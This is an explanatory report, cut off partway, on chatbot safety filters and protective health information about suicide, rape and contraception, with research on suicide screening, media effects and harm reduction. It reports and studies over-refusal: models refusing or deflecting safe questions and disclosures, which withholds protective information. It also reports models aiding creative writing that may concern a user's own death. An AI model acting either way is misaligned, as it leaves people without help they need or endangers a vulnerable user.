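# Safety Filters and Protective Health Information: Suicide, Sexual Violence and Sexuality

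## What information is at stake, and what stands in its way?

Safety filters are the parts of an AI system, or of the network around it, that stop the system from answering on a topic. Some are refusals that a developer trains into a model. Others are separate programs that screen messages, rules that an app adds, age checks, or software that blocks websites. Developers use them to keep chatbots such as ChatGPT from helping people hurt themselves or others, and apply them with particular care to suicide, sexual violence and sex. But a great deal of information on these topics is protective health information, which lowers a person's risk of harm. A filter that blocks by topic alone withholds this information along with the dangerous information.

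Long before chatbots existed, people asked doctors, friends and search engines how to tell whether a friend was suicidal, what to do in the first days after a rape, and whether their contraceptive pill still worked if they had missed one.

If the system declines the first question, the person worried about a friend does not learn the warning signs, such as talking about being a burden, giving away treasured belongings or withdrawing from other people. They also get no advice on how to raise the subject. Public health workers want people to know this. The Public Health Communications Collaborative, in *New data on suicide risks among ChatGPT users sparks online debate*, suggested that health communicators use the debate over AI and mental health to publicise warning signs of suicide.

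For the person who was raped, the main loss is time, because preventive medicine against HIV has to start within 72 hours, and emergency contraception works best early and does not work much beyond five days. What to do about a missed pill depends on details that few people know, even though the problem looks trivial by comparison. One forgotten tablet makes little difference with most combined pills, but a delay of three hours calls for extra protection with some progestogen-only pills. Someone who guesses wrong may have unprotected sex without knowing it, or may wait too long for emergency contraception.

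People in all three situations could look elsewhere, and many would. Missing this information does the most harm to those who went to a chatbot because they had nobody to ask, or could not bear to ask anyone.

### Where filters act

The innermost filter is in the model itself. A developer trains the model on examples and ratings of good and bad replies until it declines certain requests or steers away from them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's process. Staff write detailed guides (called taxonomies) to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. Clinicians review the definitions, write model answers and rate the system's replies, and the company then trains the model further and measures again. More than 170 clinicians took part in that round, though the developer still makes the decisions. Tang, Qian and colleagues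 (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support and of professionals who treat such people, complain that laboratories and product teams usually design refusals with little input from either group. In OpenAI's account, clinicians have a large part in the process, which addresses half of that complaint, but users appear mainly as a source of data and as subjects of research.

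A company can run classifiers, programs that score text for risk, alongside a model. An input classifier reads what the user wrote, and an output classifier reads what the model is about to send. Depending on the score, the company's software may block the message, replace the reply or do something less visible. OpenAI, for instance, reroutes some sensitive conversations to models that it considers safer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also describes a feature that lets an adult name another adult in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify that person. A company that runs a model on its own service controls these classifiers, and firms that build on the model can add more.

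OpenAI has more recently added memory to ChatGPT's safeguards. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can therefore answer the same question more guardedly than it did a week earlier because of something the person wrote in a different conversation.

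The company behind an app adds its own rules. It can give the model standing instructions, so that a homework helper, for example, will not discuss sex, and it can put its own material around the replies. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce examined this layer as part of a large test of how AI systems respond to simulated users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access so that it could compare their consumer chatbots with the versions they sell to software developers. Apart from banners pointing to crisis resources, the consumer chatbots were not generally safer, so most of the caution in these companies' own products seems to come from the model's training. Other firms' apps may have far stricter instructions or hardly any, and the comparison does not settle much about them.

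Age gates sort users before a conversation starts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August 2026 the company has automatically moved users to a teenage version of ChatGPT if its system estimates that they are under 18, or if they give an age between 13 and 17. The system may mistake an adult who writes like a sixteen-year-old for a teenager, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* lists quiet hours, voice mode and image generation among the settings parents can manage. Parents can also receive alerts about possible self-harm.

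Web-blocking software is the oldest of these filters and the furthest from the model. Schools, libraries, employers, parents and internet providers install it on devices or networks to block sites by address, category or keyword. It can block the chatbot itself or just the pages the chatbot links to. For example, a pupil who asks about contraception might get a link to a sexual health clinic's site that the school's filter blocks.

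Users usually cannot tell which of these filters acted. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a developer cannot unblock pages on a school's network by retraining its model.

### From full answer to bare refusal

Some replies fall between a full answer and a refusal. Suppose a parent asks how to make the house safer for a suicidal teenager, and which things in it are the most dangerous. A full answer would address both questions. A safe completion would give the useful and safe part and leave out the dangerous detail. It would tell the parent to remove or lock away anything the teenager might use, and explain how to talk about it and when to call for emergency help, but it would not rank anything by how deadly it is. A referral-only response would only give the number of a crisis line or tell the parent to see a professional. A bare refusal would say that the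 system cannot discuss the subject.

OpenAI describes its safe completion approach in similar terms, as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where it safely can. Tang and colleagues instead count as a refusal any reply that fails, openly or not, to engage with the request in the way the situation leads the user to expect. This includes replies that change the subject, some of which a developer might call safe completions. By that standard, the parent with the hotline number was refused, even if the system worded its reply kindly.

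Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, offer a finer scale. They used an AI judge to label replies to people who wrote about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and fixed rules then placed each reply in one of five categories:

- nonresponsive
- explicit refusal
- deferral, where a referral or a disclaimer about the system's abilities takes the place of an answer
- generic non-engagement
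- engaged

A referral does not count against a reply that also addresses what the person wrote. This rule is sensible because a crisis line at the end of a useful answer does not make it less useful. It also means that two studies of the same model can report very different refusal rates, if one counts only explicit refusals and the other counts every reply that does not address what the person wrote.

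### Four kinds of message

Filters are most likely to make mistakes when messages with different purposes use the same words. For example, four people might use the word "suicide" in different ways. The first writes that they have been thinking about it for weeks. This is a disclosure, a statement about oneself that may contain no question. The second asks what the warning signs are, which is an information question. The third asks on someone else's behalf, wanting to know what to say to a brother who has stopped answering the phone. The fourth makes an operational request, which asks for details that would help someone carry out self-harm or violence.

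Only the operational request is for something the system should withhold. Yet Goel and colleagues found signs that models treat disclosures in much the same way. They identified a pattern of internal activity that separates generic harmful instructions from harmless ones, using no examples about suicide or self-harm. When models processed posts from people in distress, this pattern helped predict which posts the models would refuse. Their analysis suggests that a person who says they want to die may trigger the same mechanism that leads models to refuse dangerous requests. They could examine the internal activity of only six models, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them.

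People who ask on behalf of a friend are sometimes asking for themselves, and a system cannot check. For much protective information, it does not need to. The warning signs of suicide are as safe for a suicidal reader as for a worried one, and the advice to stay in contact and seek help is useful to both. The uncertainty matters when the question moves towards operational detail, where the claim to be asking for a friend should carry little weight.

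A single message may not show which kind it is. OpenAI argues in a 2026 post that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. Transluce found that models can still miss such context. In its simulations, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they still helped with creative writing even when the details suggested that the story might be about the user's own death. Considering earlier messages can also make a filter too suspicious, if one sad remark early in a long conversation leads it to treat every later health question as a warning sign.

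### Two errors

A filter can fail by refusing safe requests, which is called over-refusal, or by answering unsafe ones. A system can avoid every dangerous answer about suicide by refusing all messages on the subject, or avoid turning away a worried friend by answering everything. A low count of one error therefore doesn't show that a filter is good unless the other error has been counted too.

Published tests often measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but not whether it also declines safe ones. Tang and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks present a model with one message at a time and score whether it correctly refuses. OpenAI's figures are more informative but have a similar gap. In October 2025 the company reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version.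 It had chosen conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it gave no separate count of safe questions that the model declined. In May 2026 it checked its safety summaries for side effects and found that replies in everyday chats stayed about as good as before. But questions about a suicidal friend are such a small part of everyday chat that this test could miss a sharp rise in refusals among them.

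A low refusal rate also does not show, by itself, that a model responds well. Goel and colleagues tested eight models, many of them small, and most hardly ever refused a disclosure. Yet an AI judge using a list of 29 possible faults found at least one in 17.8% to 63.9% of replies to posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, depending on the model. The main fault was inattention to what the person had written. When the researchers told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more often, but their replies did not reliably become safer. Clinicians' instructions on how to respond reduced both refusals and faults. So reducing one kind of error does not have to increase the other by as much, at least in models that perform poorly to begin with.

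Detecting danger still involves some trade-off. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Experts also don't always agree on what counts as an error. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

### How many people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, including thoughts without a plan.

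OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users that month, which means about 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The company's next account of this work, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new estimate of the share showing these signs. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put weekly users at 1.2 billion by late September. If the 2025 share still holds, about 1.8 million of them show these signs each week.

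That assumption may not hold. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the result substantially, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. The newer total may also cover more than ChatGPT, since the company described it as "collective". The estimate excludes users of other companies' chatbots.

The 0.15% figure also leaves out most of the people this section began with. Someone who asks about a friend's warning signs shows no suicidal intent, so they should not be counted. OpenAI's estimates cover mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but not questions about rape or contraception.

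## Does talking about suicide make it more likely?

One argument for keeping chatbots off the subject of suicide is that mentioning it could give someone the idea, or push a person already considering it closer to acting. Doctors, schools and ethics committees worried about this long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested it in several ways. Some asked people about suicidal thoughts and checked whether the thoughts became more common. Others counted deaths after the press reported a suicide. Still others gave people a story about someone who had come through a crisis, then measured suicidal thoughts. The results differ because a nurse's question about suicidal thoughts is very different from a week of front-page coverage of a singer's death.

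### Asking about suicidal thoughts

*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 papers, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who answered questions about suicide. *On the iatrogenic risk of assessing suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) pooled the results of 13 articles and also found no significant harm.

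Suicidal thoughts come and go, so a study that follows only people who were asked about suicide can't show what would have happened if they hadn't been asked. *What's the harm in asking*, a 2022 review by Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, rated 17 studies and pooled the eight that compared people who were asked with people who were not. It found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress, either immediately or later. The strongest evidence came from eight randomised trials. The reviewers wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion. Their caution is justified, because a non-significant result from a handful of studies can hide a small effect in either direction.

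The effect of talking about suicide, if any, may be small and helpful. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants* (Stritzke, Page and Brown, 2018) combined 18 studies in which people answered questions about suicide or saw material about it. On average, participants improved slightly.

Much of the worry is about young people. Madelyn Gould, an epidemiologist who led a study of school students, told Psychiatric News that neither suicidality nor distress increased among the students who answered questions about suicide. Teenagers who had been in psychiatric hospitals reported fewer suicidal thoughts when they were questioned every six months for up to two years, according to *What's the harm in asking about suicidal ideation*. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to enter hospital when they are at their worst, and many of these teenagers would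 probably have improved anyway.

There was almost no evidence for younger children until recently. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (Hennefield, Luking and colleagues, 2026) followed 192 children aged 8 to 12 for a year, sending them a short set of questions by text or e-mail. The questions covered whether, in the past week, the child had wished to be dead, felt that others would be better off without them, or thought of killing themselves. A further question was about current intent. The 124 children with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour received the questions weekly, and the 68 without one received them monthly. A "yes" to any question counted as a positive screen.

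The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, a commentary on the study, reports that 7% of screens in the higher-risk group were positive and that this share did not grow over the weeks. The odds of a positive screen changed by a factor of 0.99 with each survey week (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.00). Answering the questions one week also made no detectable difference to the next week's result.

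The evidence is thinner for the children with no history, the group in whom a question could plant a new idea. Only 1.6% of their screens were positive, which is at most 13 screens, since the 68 children each answered no more than 12 times. Their odds of a positive screen rose by a factor of 1.04 per survey week (1.00 to 1.09), just short of statistical significance. The study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked, so we can't tell whether this slight rise was due to chance, getting older (which the analysis tried to remove) or something else. Hennefield and colleagues consider screening safe enough for clinicians to go ahead, but they do not claim that it carries no risk.

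Questions about suicide that are safe to ask may still do little good. The American Academy of Pediatrics has called since 2023 for yearly suicide-risk screening from the age of 12, as *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* describes. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on which screening tests are worthwhile, found in 2022 that there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening children and adolescents, and concluded the same for adults in 2023. The two positions can be reconciled. *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* (2019) linked positive screens in children's emergency departments to later suicidal behaviour, and suggested that screening may be especially good at finding at-risk patients who had come in for some other reason. Screening can therefore identify people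 at risk, but whether this prevents attempts depends on the care that follows, and reviewers have not found proof that it does.

The research gives little reason to fear that a chatbot will do harm simply by asking a user directly about suicidal thoughts. But in a clinic or a well-run study, somebody is usually ready to act on a worrying answer, while a chatbot may only be able to send another message. The wording also matters. The National Elf Service cites research in which young people found risk-assessment tools inflexible and potentially invalidating, and family doctors worried that blunt questions would damage their relationship with a patient. A chatbot that interrupts a conversation to run through a checklist could have the same effect.

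### News of a suicide

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself, and people across Europe then reported a spate of copycat suicides. Researchers therefore call a rise in suicides after certain media reports the Werther effect. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most thorough estimate of the effect's size. It covers 31 studies that compared suicides before and after news coverage, and bases its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

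| What the press covered | What the studies counted | Change (95% confidence interval) | Studies | Typical follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 13% more (8% to 18% more) | 14 | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 30% more (18% to 44% more) | 11 | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | All suicides | 0.2% more (0.3% fewer to 0.8% more) | 5 | 1 day |

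The 30% rise applies only to suicides by the method that newspapers described, though people often quote it as if it applied to all suicides. The rise in all suicides is 13%. Suppose that 100 people in a country die by suicide in an ordinary month, 20 of them by the method that newspapers then describe. A 13% rise overall means 13 more deaths, and a 30% rise in that method accounts for six of them. A more common method would account for more of the 13.

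It also fits the view in the meta-analysis that knowledge of a method is only part of the explanation. The paper lists three possible mechanisms. Readers may identify with the person who died, which would explain why suicides rose more in studies of entertainers (17%) than in studies of other celebrities (8%). Heavy coverage may make suicide seem a normal response to trouble. A description of the method may also bring it to mind for someone already thinking about suicide and help turn the thought into a plan.

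The 13% is an average of very uneven results. The pattern of published studies suggests that some studies with small or no effects were never published, which would make the true figure lower. When the researchers added weaker studies, or kept only one of three studies about the actor Robin Williams, the estimate dropped to 10%. But some of the people counted as celebrities were regional politicians whom most people had never heard of, so the figure may be too low for the very famous. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviews research in which imitation mainly followed the deaths of entertainers and political figures, but not of notorious villains or business leaders. One of the studies covered 109 celebrity suicides in Japan and found an immediate rise of 4.7%.

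The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether the subject itself is dangerous, but it has the weakest evidence. Only five studies were included, mostly from one part of the world, and they usually tracked suicides for a single day. The estimate is per article, so an effect too small to detect could add up over weeks of heavy coverage. "General reporting" also combines stories about deaths with discussions of prevention, and their effects might cancel out.

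*Is the narrative the message* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,367 articles about suicide that reached readers in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. It compared the number of suicides in the city in the week before publication with the number in each of the four weeks after. An article counted as potentially harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide, or described anyone else's and included the method. It counted as potentially protective if it mentioned no suicidal act and contained at least one helpful element, such as alternatives to suicide, a message of hope, or advice on how to recognise and approach a suicidal person. Suicides rose after the 2,882 potentially harmful articles, fell after the 355 potentially protective ones, and hardly changed after the remaining 3,130.

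The protective category included information that a worried friend might ask a chatbot for, such as advice about warning signs. The study can't show that this advice alone prevents deaths, because the researchers grouped it with four other elements. Many articles also appeared in the same weeks, but the analysis treated each as a separate event, so it is hard to attribute any change to one kind of story. The results are still evidence against the idea that all coverage of suicide works in the same direction.

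### Stories of people who recovered

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who came through a crisis. It is named after the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, who prepares to kill himself until three boys remind him that he has another way out. The first study of the effect, in 2010, linked press reports of this kind to a small drop in suicides. Most later researchers have run randomised trials, which show cause and effect better than counts of deaths after news stories do, but they measure suicidal thoughts, not deaths.

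Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the original data from eight trials with 2,350 participants. Six trials took place in Austria and two in Australia. Participants read an article, watched a video or documentary, or visited a website. The control groups got similar material on an unrelated subject, such as a railway project or the Boy Scouts.

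The main analysis used six trials of personal stories and included only people who were already vulnerable, for instance because they had scored above the median for suicidal thoughts at the start. These are the people editors and developers would be most afraid to upset. Among the 569 people in this group, the stories reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.39), a small effect. Among all participants in the same trials, the reduction was 0.06, which could easily be chance.

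The effect on help-seeking was unclear. Four trials measured whether vulnerable people became more willing to look for help, and the pooled difference was 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.43. The stories may make people more willing to seek help, make no difference or slightly discourage them. The evidence for the effect on suicidal thoughts is also limited. Half of the eight trials measured it straight after the story, and none measured it later than four weeks. In most trials, researchers inferred the level of suicidal thinking from questionnaires about reasons for living and beliefs about coping.

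Braun, Till and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, tested a video on 299 people aged 14 to 19 in Vienna. High school students made the video, in which a 17-year-old boy spends just under five minutes describing a past suicidal crisis and how a teacher, friends and professionals helped him through it. The control group watched the same boy talk about food and fitness. Immediately afterwards, the group that watched the suicide prevention video scored 0.09 points lower than the control group for suicidal thoughts, on a scale from 1 to 6. Four weeks later the gap was still 0.09 points, but the estimate was less precise and no longer statistically significant.

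Four weeks after watching the video, viewers were more willing to seek help than they had been at the start, but willingness had also risen a little in the control group, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The effect was clearer immediately after the video. Teenagers who identified more with the boy had larger drops in suicidal thoughts, which suggests that the storyteller matters. The trial focused on adolescents, but only 82 participants were under 18.

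*Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in two Viennese hospitals that gives more reason for caution. The 172 patients, nearly all inpatients, each received one of two newspaper articles. One was an interview with a person who had come close to a suicide attempt, called a crisis line and recovered, and the other was about a local environmental campaign. A week after reading the interview, patients with mood disorders such as depression had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts than similar patients who had read the other article. Immediately after reading it, patients with other diagnoses had slightly more suicidal thoughts, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that increase was statistically significant. The interview also lowered readers' mood for a while and briefly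 made them more inclined to call a crisis line.

The trial included only 73 patients without a mood disorder, and they had many different diagnoses, so it cannot show who might be at risk from such a story. It does show that a well-meant message can affect two vulnerable people differently. Unlike an article, a chatbot could adjust to the person if it had good reason to think that one approach would suit them better, but this trial is too small to provide that reason.

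Much of this material is longer than a typical chatbot reply. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports an experiment with social media posts, which are closer to that length. The posts were modelled on the account of a man who survived a suicide attempt and now speaks publicly about recovery. Popular culture offers examples of both effects. Calls to the US crisis line rose sharply after the rapper Logic released a song with its phone number as the title, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed the song most on social media. After the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a television drama about a girl's suicide, suicides increased among the young people it was aimed at. Neither case proves that the song or the series caused the change.

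Recovery stories are scarce in the news. They made up a small share of the Toronto articles, while about three-quarters of the articles mentioned a death by suicide. A young man interviewed for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* had read many reports of suicides but could not remember one about someone who had overcome suicidal thoughts.

### What the guidelines leave out and put in

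Public health bodies have turned this research into safe messaging guidelines, which explain how to speak about suicide in public without raising the risk of further suicides. The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued its guidelines for journalists in 2000 and last updated them in 2023, with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) lists the 14 recommendations in the WHO guidelines.

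Eight of them are things to avoid. Journalists should not:

- make suicide the top story or repeat such stories unduly
- describe the method
- name the location or give details of it
- sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution to problems
- reduce a suicide to a single cause
- use sensational headlines
- use photographs, recordings or social media links
- report the details of a suicide note

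Under three others, journalists should include accurate information about where to find help, facts about suicide and its prevention, and stories of how people cope with stress or suicidal thoughts. Under the remaining three, they should be careful when covering celebrity suicides, be careful when interviewing bereaved or suicidal people, and look after their own wellbeing.

The advice on prominence and repetition comes closest to restricting the subject, but it concerns only how much attention a newspaper gives to deaths. A newspaper could follow every recommendation and still print a full page on warning signs and how to ask a friend about suicide. If it refused to mention suicide, it would avoid everything on the list above but provide none of the information the WHO asks for.

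It is harder to show that the guidelines reduce suicides. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries that looked at reporting, suicides or both before and after guidelines came out. The share of articles that left out the method rose by about a third, and the share that educated readers about suicide and prevention rose by 56%. Only three studies counted suicides. Together they found 3% fewer afterwards, with an interval from 16% fewer to 11% more, so the guidelines may have saved many lives or none. The largest fall was in Austria, where it was clearest in regions whose journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. The case for leaving out methods therefore rests mainly on what happens after newspapers describe them.

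The WHO wrote its advice for newsrooms, and it doesn't reach young people who discuss suicide with one another online. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, developed the #chatsafe guidelines for them. The guidelines discourage posts that describe methods or places, glamorise suicide or present it as a solution to problems. They encourage posts that offer hope, say that suicide is preventable and point to help. They also explain how to respond to a friend who posts something worrying. Chatbots often have to respond to such messages, which journalists rarely do.

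*Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* (Thorn, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes 11 workshops held with 134 people aged 17 to 25 to develop a campaign promoting the guidelines. The participants wanted tools to help themselves and their friends, control over what they saw, and language that was not too directive. Most said afterwards that they felt better able to recognise and support someone at risk. Of the 131 who filled in a survey, 116 said the workshop was safe, but eight said it had made them feel suicidal and six were unsure whether it had.

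Those eight people suggest that a conversation about suicide can be hard on a few people even when it helps most, which the reassuring averages from the screening studies can hide. There was no comparison group, so some of the eight might have felt suicidal that day anyway, and several hours of discussion are much more intense than a short questionnaire. The organisers had planned for distress by having each participant fill in a plan with coping strategies and emergency contacts, and by making a psychologist available during and after every workshop.

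### From a newspaper to a chatbot

Journalists leave out dangerous details because they cannot know who is reading. A chatbot's reply goes to one person, who has usually said something about why they are asking. That person may be in much greater danger than the average newspaper reader, but the chatbot can find out more about them from what they have written or by asking. Some of the advice for newspapers therefore suits chatbots well, but some hardly applies, and chatbots also need guidance that it doesn't include.

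The advice against describing methods applies most directly to chatbots, and it matters more in a conversation because a user can ask again, rephrase the question or split it into parts, while a newspaper reader who wants more detail has to look elsewhere. A model therefore has to follow the rule throughout the conversation, including in stories and role-play. In Transluce's simulations, models helped with creative writing that might have been about the user's own death, which shows how a rule that newspapers apply to single articles can fail in a conversation. A model can't avoid the subject of methods completely, though, because advice on keeping dangerous things out of a suicidal person's reach has to mention them in some form.

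The recommendations on headlines, photographs and the top story have no obvious counterpart in a private chat, and neither does the celebrity effect unless the user brings up a famous person's death. If identification with an admired person accounts for much of the 13% rise, then a plain answer about warning signs lacks one of the main causes of the Werther effect. This is an inference, since the studies did not look at conversations. The risk of making suicide seem normal may be greater in a chat, because a user can return to the subject every night for months, while news coverage ends after a few days. Model responses that repeatedly affirm that things are hopeless could do harm even if they never name a method.

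The research on recovery stories is harder to apply to chatbots. In the trials, a person usually described their own crisis, and in the Vienna video trial, how much viewers identified with that person helped explain the benefit. A chatbot has no such past and would mislead the user if it made one up, but it could pass on a real person's account or link to one. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues widened their 2022 analysis to include messages from peers and professionals, the reduction in suicidal thoughts shrank from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. General encouragement from a chatbot may be closer to those messages than to a survivor's story.

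*Applying language models for suicide prevention* (2025) uses language models to check whether news articles follow the WHO's safe messaging guidelines. Spotting a romanticised headline is easier than following the guidelines through an hour's conversation with someone in distress. Goel and colleagues' tests, in which clinicians' instructions improved replies, were closer to a chatbot's task.

The evidence is weakest for people in immediate danger. The hospital trial excluded patients at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, and the newspaper studies counted deaths across whole populations but had no data on what any one person had read. The screening research supports asking someone in immediate danger directly about suicidal thoughts, but it does not cover what a chatbot should write if they say yes.

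## Does information about sex and drugs encourage risk or reduce harm?

People worry that mentioning suicide could plant an idea. Teenagers already know that sex and drugs exist, so the worry there is that people who learn how to do something more safely may do it more. Governments and schools have argued about this for forty years. Some acted on the worry and others dismissed it, so researchers can compare them.

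### Harm reduction and risk compensation

Harm reduction means lowering the damage done by a risky behaviour without making abstinence a condition of help. Its best-known form began with people who inject drugs, through informal exchanges of used needles for clean ones in the 1970s. The Dutch government approved the first official scheme in the early to mid-1980s, and Britain and Australia had followed by 1986. By 2020, about 86 countries had at least one harm reduction programme for drug use, mostly to prevent infections from shared equipment. The reasoning is that people who are not ready to stop using drugs should still be protected from HIV.

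The main objection to providing information about sex and drugs is risk compensation. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) defines this as taking greater risks because a public health measure has made an activity seem less dangerous. For example, drivers with anti-lock brakes have followed the car in front more closely. Economists call much the same thing moral hazard.

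Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, bases the objection on total harm, which is the number of people who use drugs multiplied by the average harm to each. If clean needles cut each person's risk of HIV by a third, the number of people injecting would have to grow by half before infections returned to their old level. But the extra people would also risk an overdose, which clean needles don't prevent. A programme could therefore reduce infections and increase deaths, so researchers need to count both.

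### Needle exchange

In *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024) examined 33 systematic reviews, 14 of them on needle exchange. They concluded that exchanges probably reduce new HIV and hepatitis C infections by 10% to 40% and halve the sharing of equipment. The first three rows of the table come from reviews they covered, and the others from a meta-analysis by Platt and colleagues, as reported in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Prevention of Common Infections Among Opioid Users* and *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*.

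| Outcome | Change with needle exchange | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HIV infection, all studies | 34% lower risk | 57% lower to 1% higher |
| HIV infection, high-quality studies | 58% lower risk | 78% to 19% lower |
| Sharing needles, pharmacy schemes | 50% lower odds | 66% to 27% lower |
| Hepatitis C, all regions | 21% lower risk | 61% lower to 61% higher |
| Hepatitis C, Europe | 76% lower risk | 91% to 38% lower |
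| Hepatitis C, North America | 25% higher risk | 37% lower to 146% higher |

The evidence that syringe exchanges reduce transmission is fairly good for HIV and unsettled for hepatitis C. This may be because a syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV, so even occasional sharing may transmit it. Tonin and colleagues rated most of the reviews as low or critically low in quality. Much of the underlying research also compares people who chose to attend an exchange with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

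The same reviews found little evidence that exchanges increase drug use. One combined 31 studies with more than 52,000 people and found that those who attended exchanges injected slightly less. Another, of 16 studies, found no significant effect on injecting behaviour.

Packham's study is the most serious evidence that harm reduction can encourage risk. It compared US counties where a syringe exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2% after an opening, but opioid deaths rose by roughly two or three per county per year. Deaths rose most in rural counties and where the exchange opened after fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, had reached the local drug supply. Packham attributes 0.5% of the national rise in opioid deaths over the period to the openings.

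This result depends on the assumption that, without the exchanges, deaths would have followed the same path in both sets of counties. That is uncertain, because a county may open an exchange when its drug problem is getting worse. Packham also had to reconstruct opening dates from a 2017 directory, which could miss programmes that had already closed, and official HIV figures were suppressed for about three-quarters of the county-years. The finding on deaths comes from more complete records than the one on HIV, so it would be wrong to accept the HIV finding and dismiss the one on deaths.

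Packham suggests that a syringe exchange could increase drug use by handing out free supplies, giving users a place to meet, and possibly signaling that the police will be lenient. None of these involves telling people how infections spread.

The dispute has practical consequences. An executive order halted US federal funding for harm reduction services in July 2025, according to Psychiatric News. Researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz modelled cuts of different sizes to syringe programmes. In their worst case, the cuts led to 39,600 additional deaths over five years. Such a model depends on assumptions about the programmes' benefits, so it can't settle whether Packham is right.

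### Naloxone

Naloxone is a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose and restores breathing. Community programmes teach people to recognise and respond to an overdose, typically in half an hour, then give them a kit to take home.

Fischer, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, pooled 41 studies published between 2003 and 2018. Participants reported the outcomes of 10,328 uses of naloxone, and 97.3% of recipients survived. Survival was highest (98.3%) when the programme had trained people who use drugs, and lowest (92.4%) when it had trained police, who often arrive late.

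These studies had no comparison groups, and some of the people given naloxone would have survived without it. Many programmes also heard back only from participants who returned, often for a refill. In the studies that relied on returning participants, the typical programme had follow-up data for about one participant in ten.

Community-wide death rates are more informative. In Massachusetts, communities that had trained a modest number of people had opioid death rates 27% lower than communities that had trained nobody, and those that had trained more people had rates 46% lower, after adjustment for other differences. In Scotland, the share of opioid-related deaths that occurred within four weeks of release from prison fell by 36% after prisons began giving departing prisoners naloxone.

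But a large US trial found no statistically significant reduction in opioid deaths. *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period*, from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that the intervention communities adopted 615 measures against overdose between January 2020 and June 2022, including 254 on overdose education and naloxone. In the last 12 months of that period, they had 47.2 opioid deaths per 100,000 people, against 51.7 in the comparison communities.

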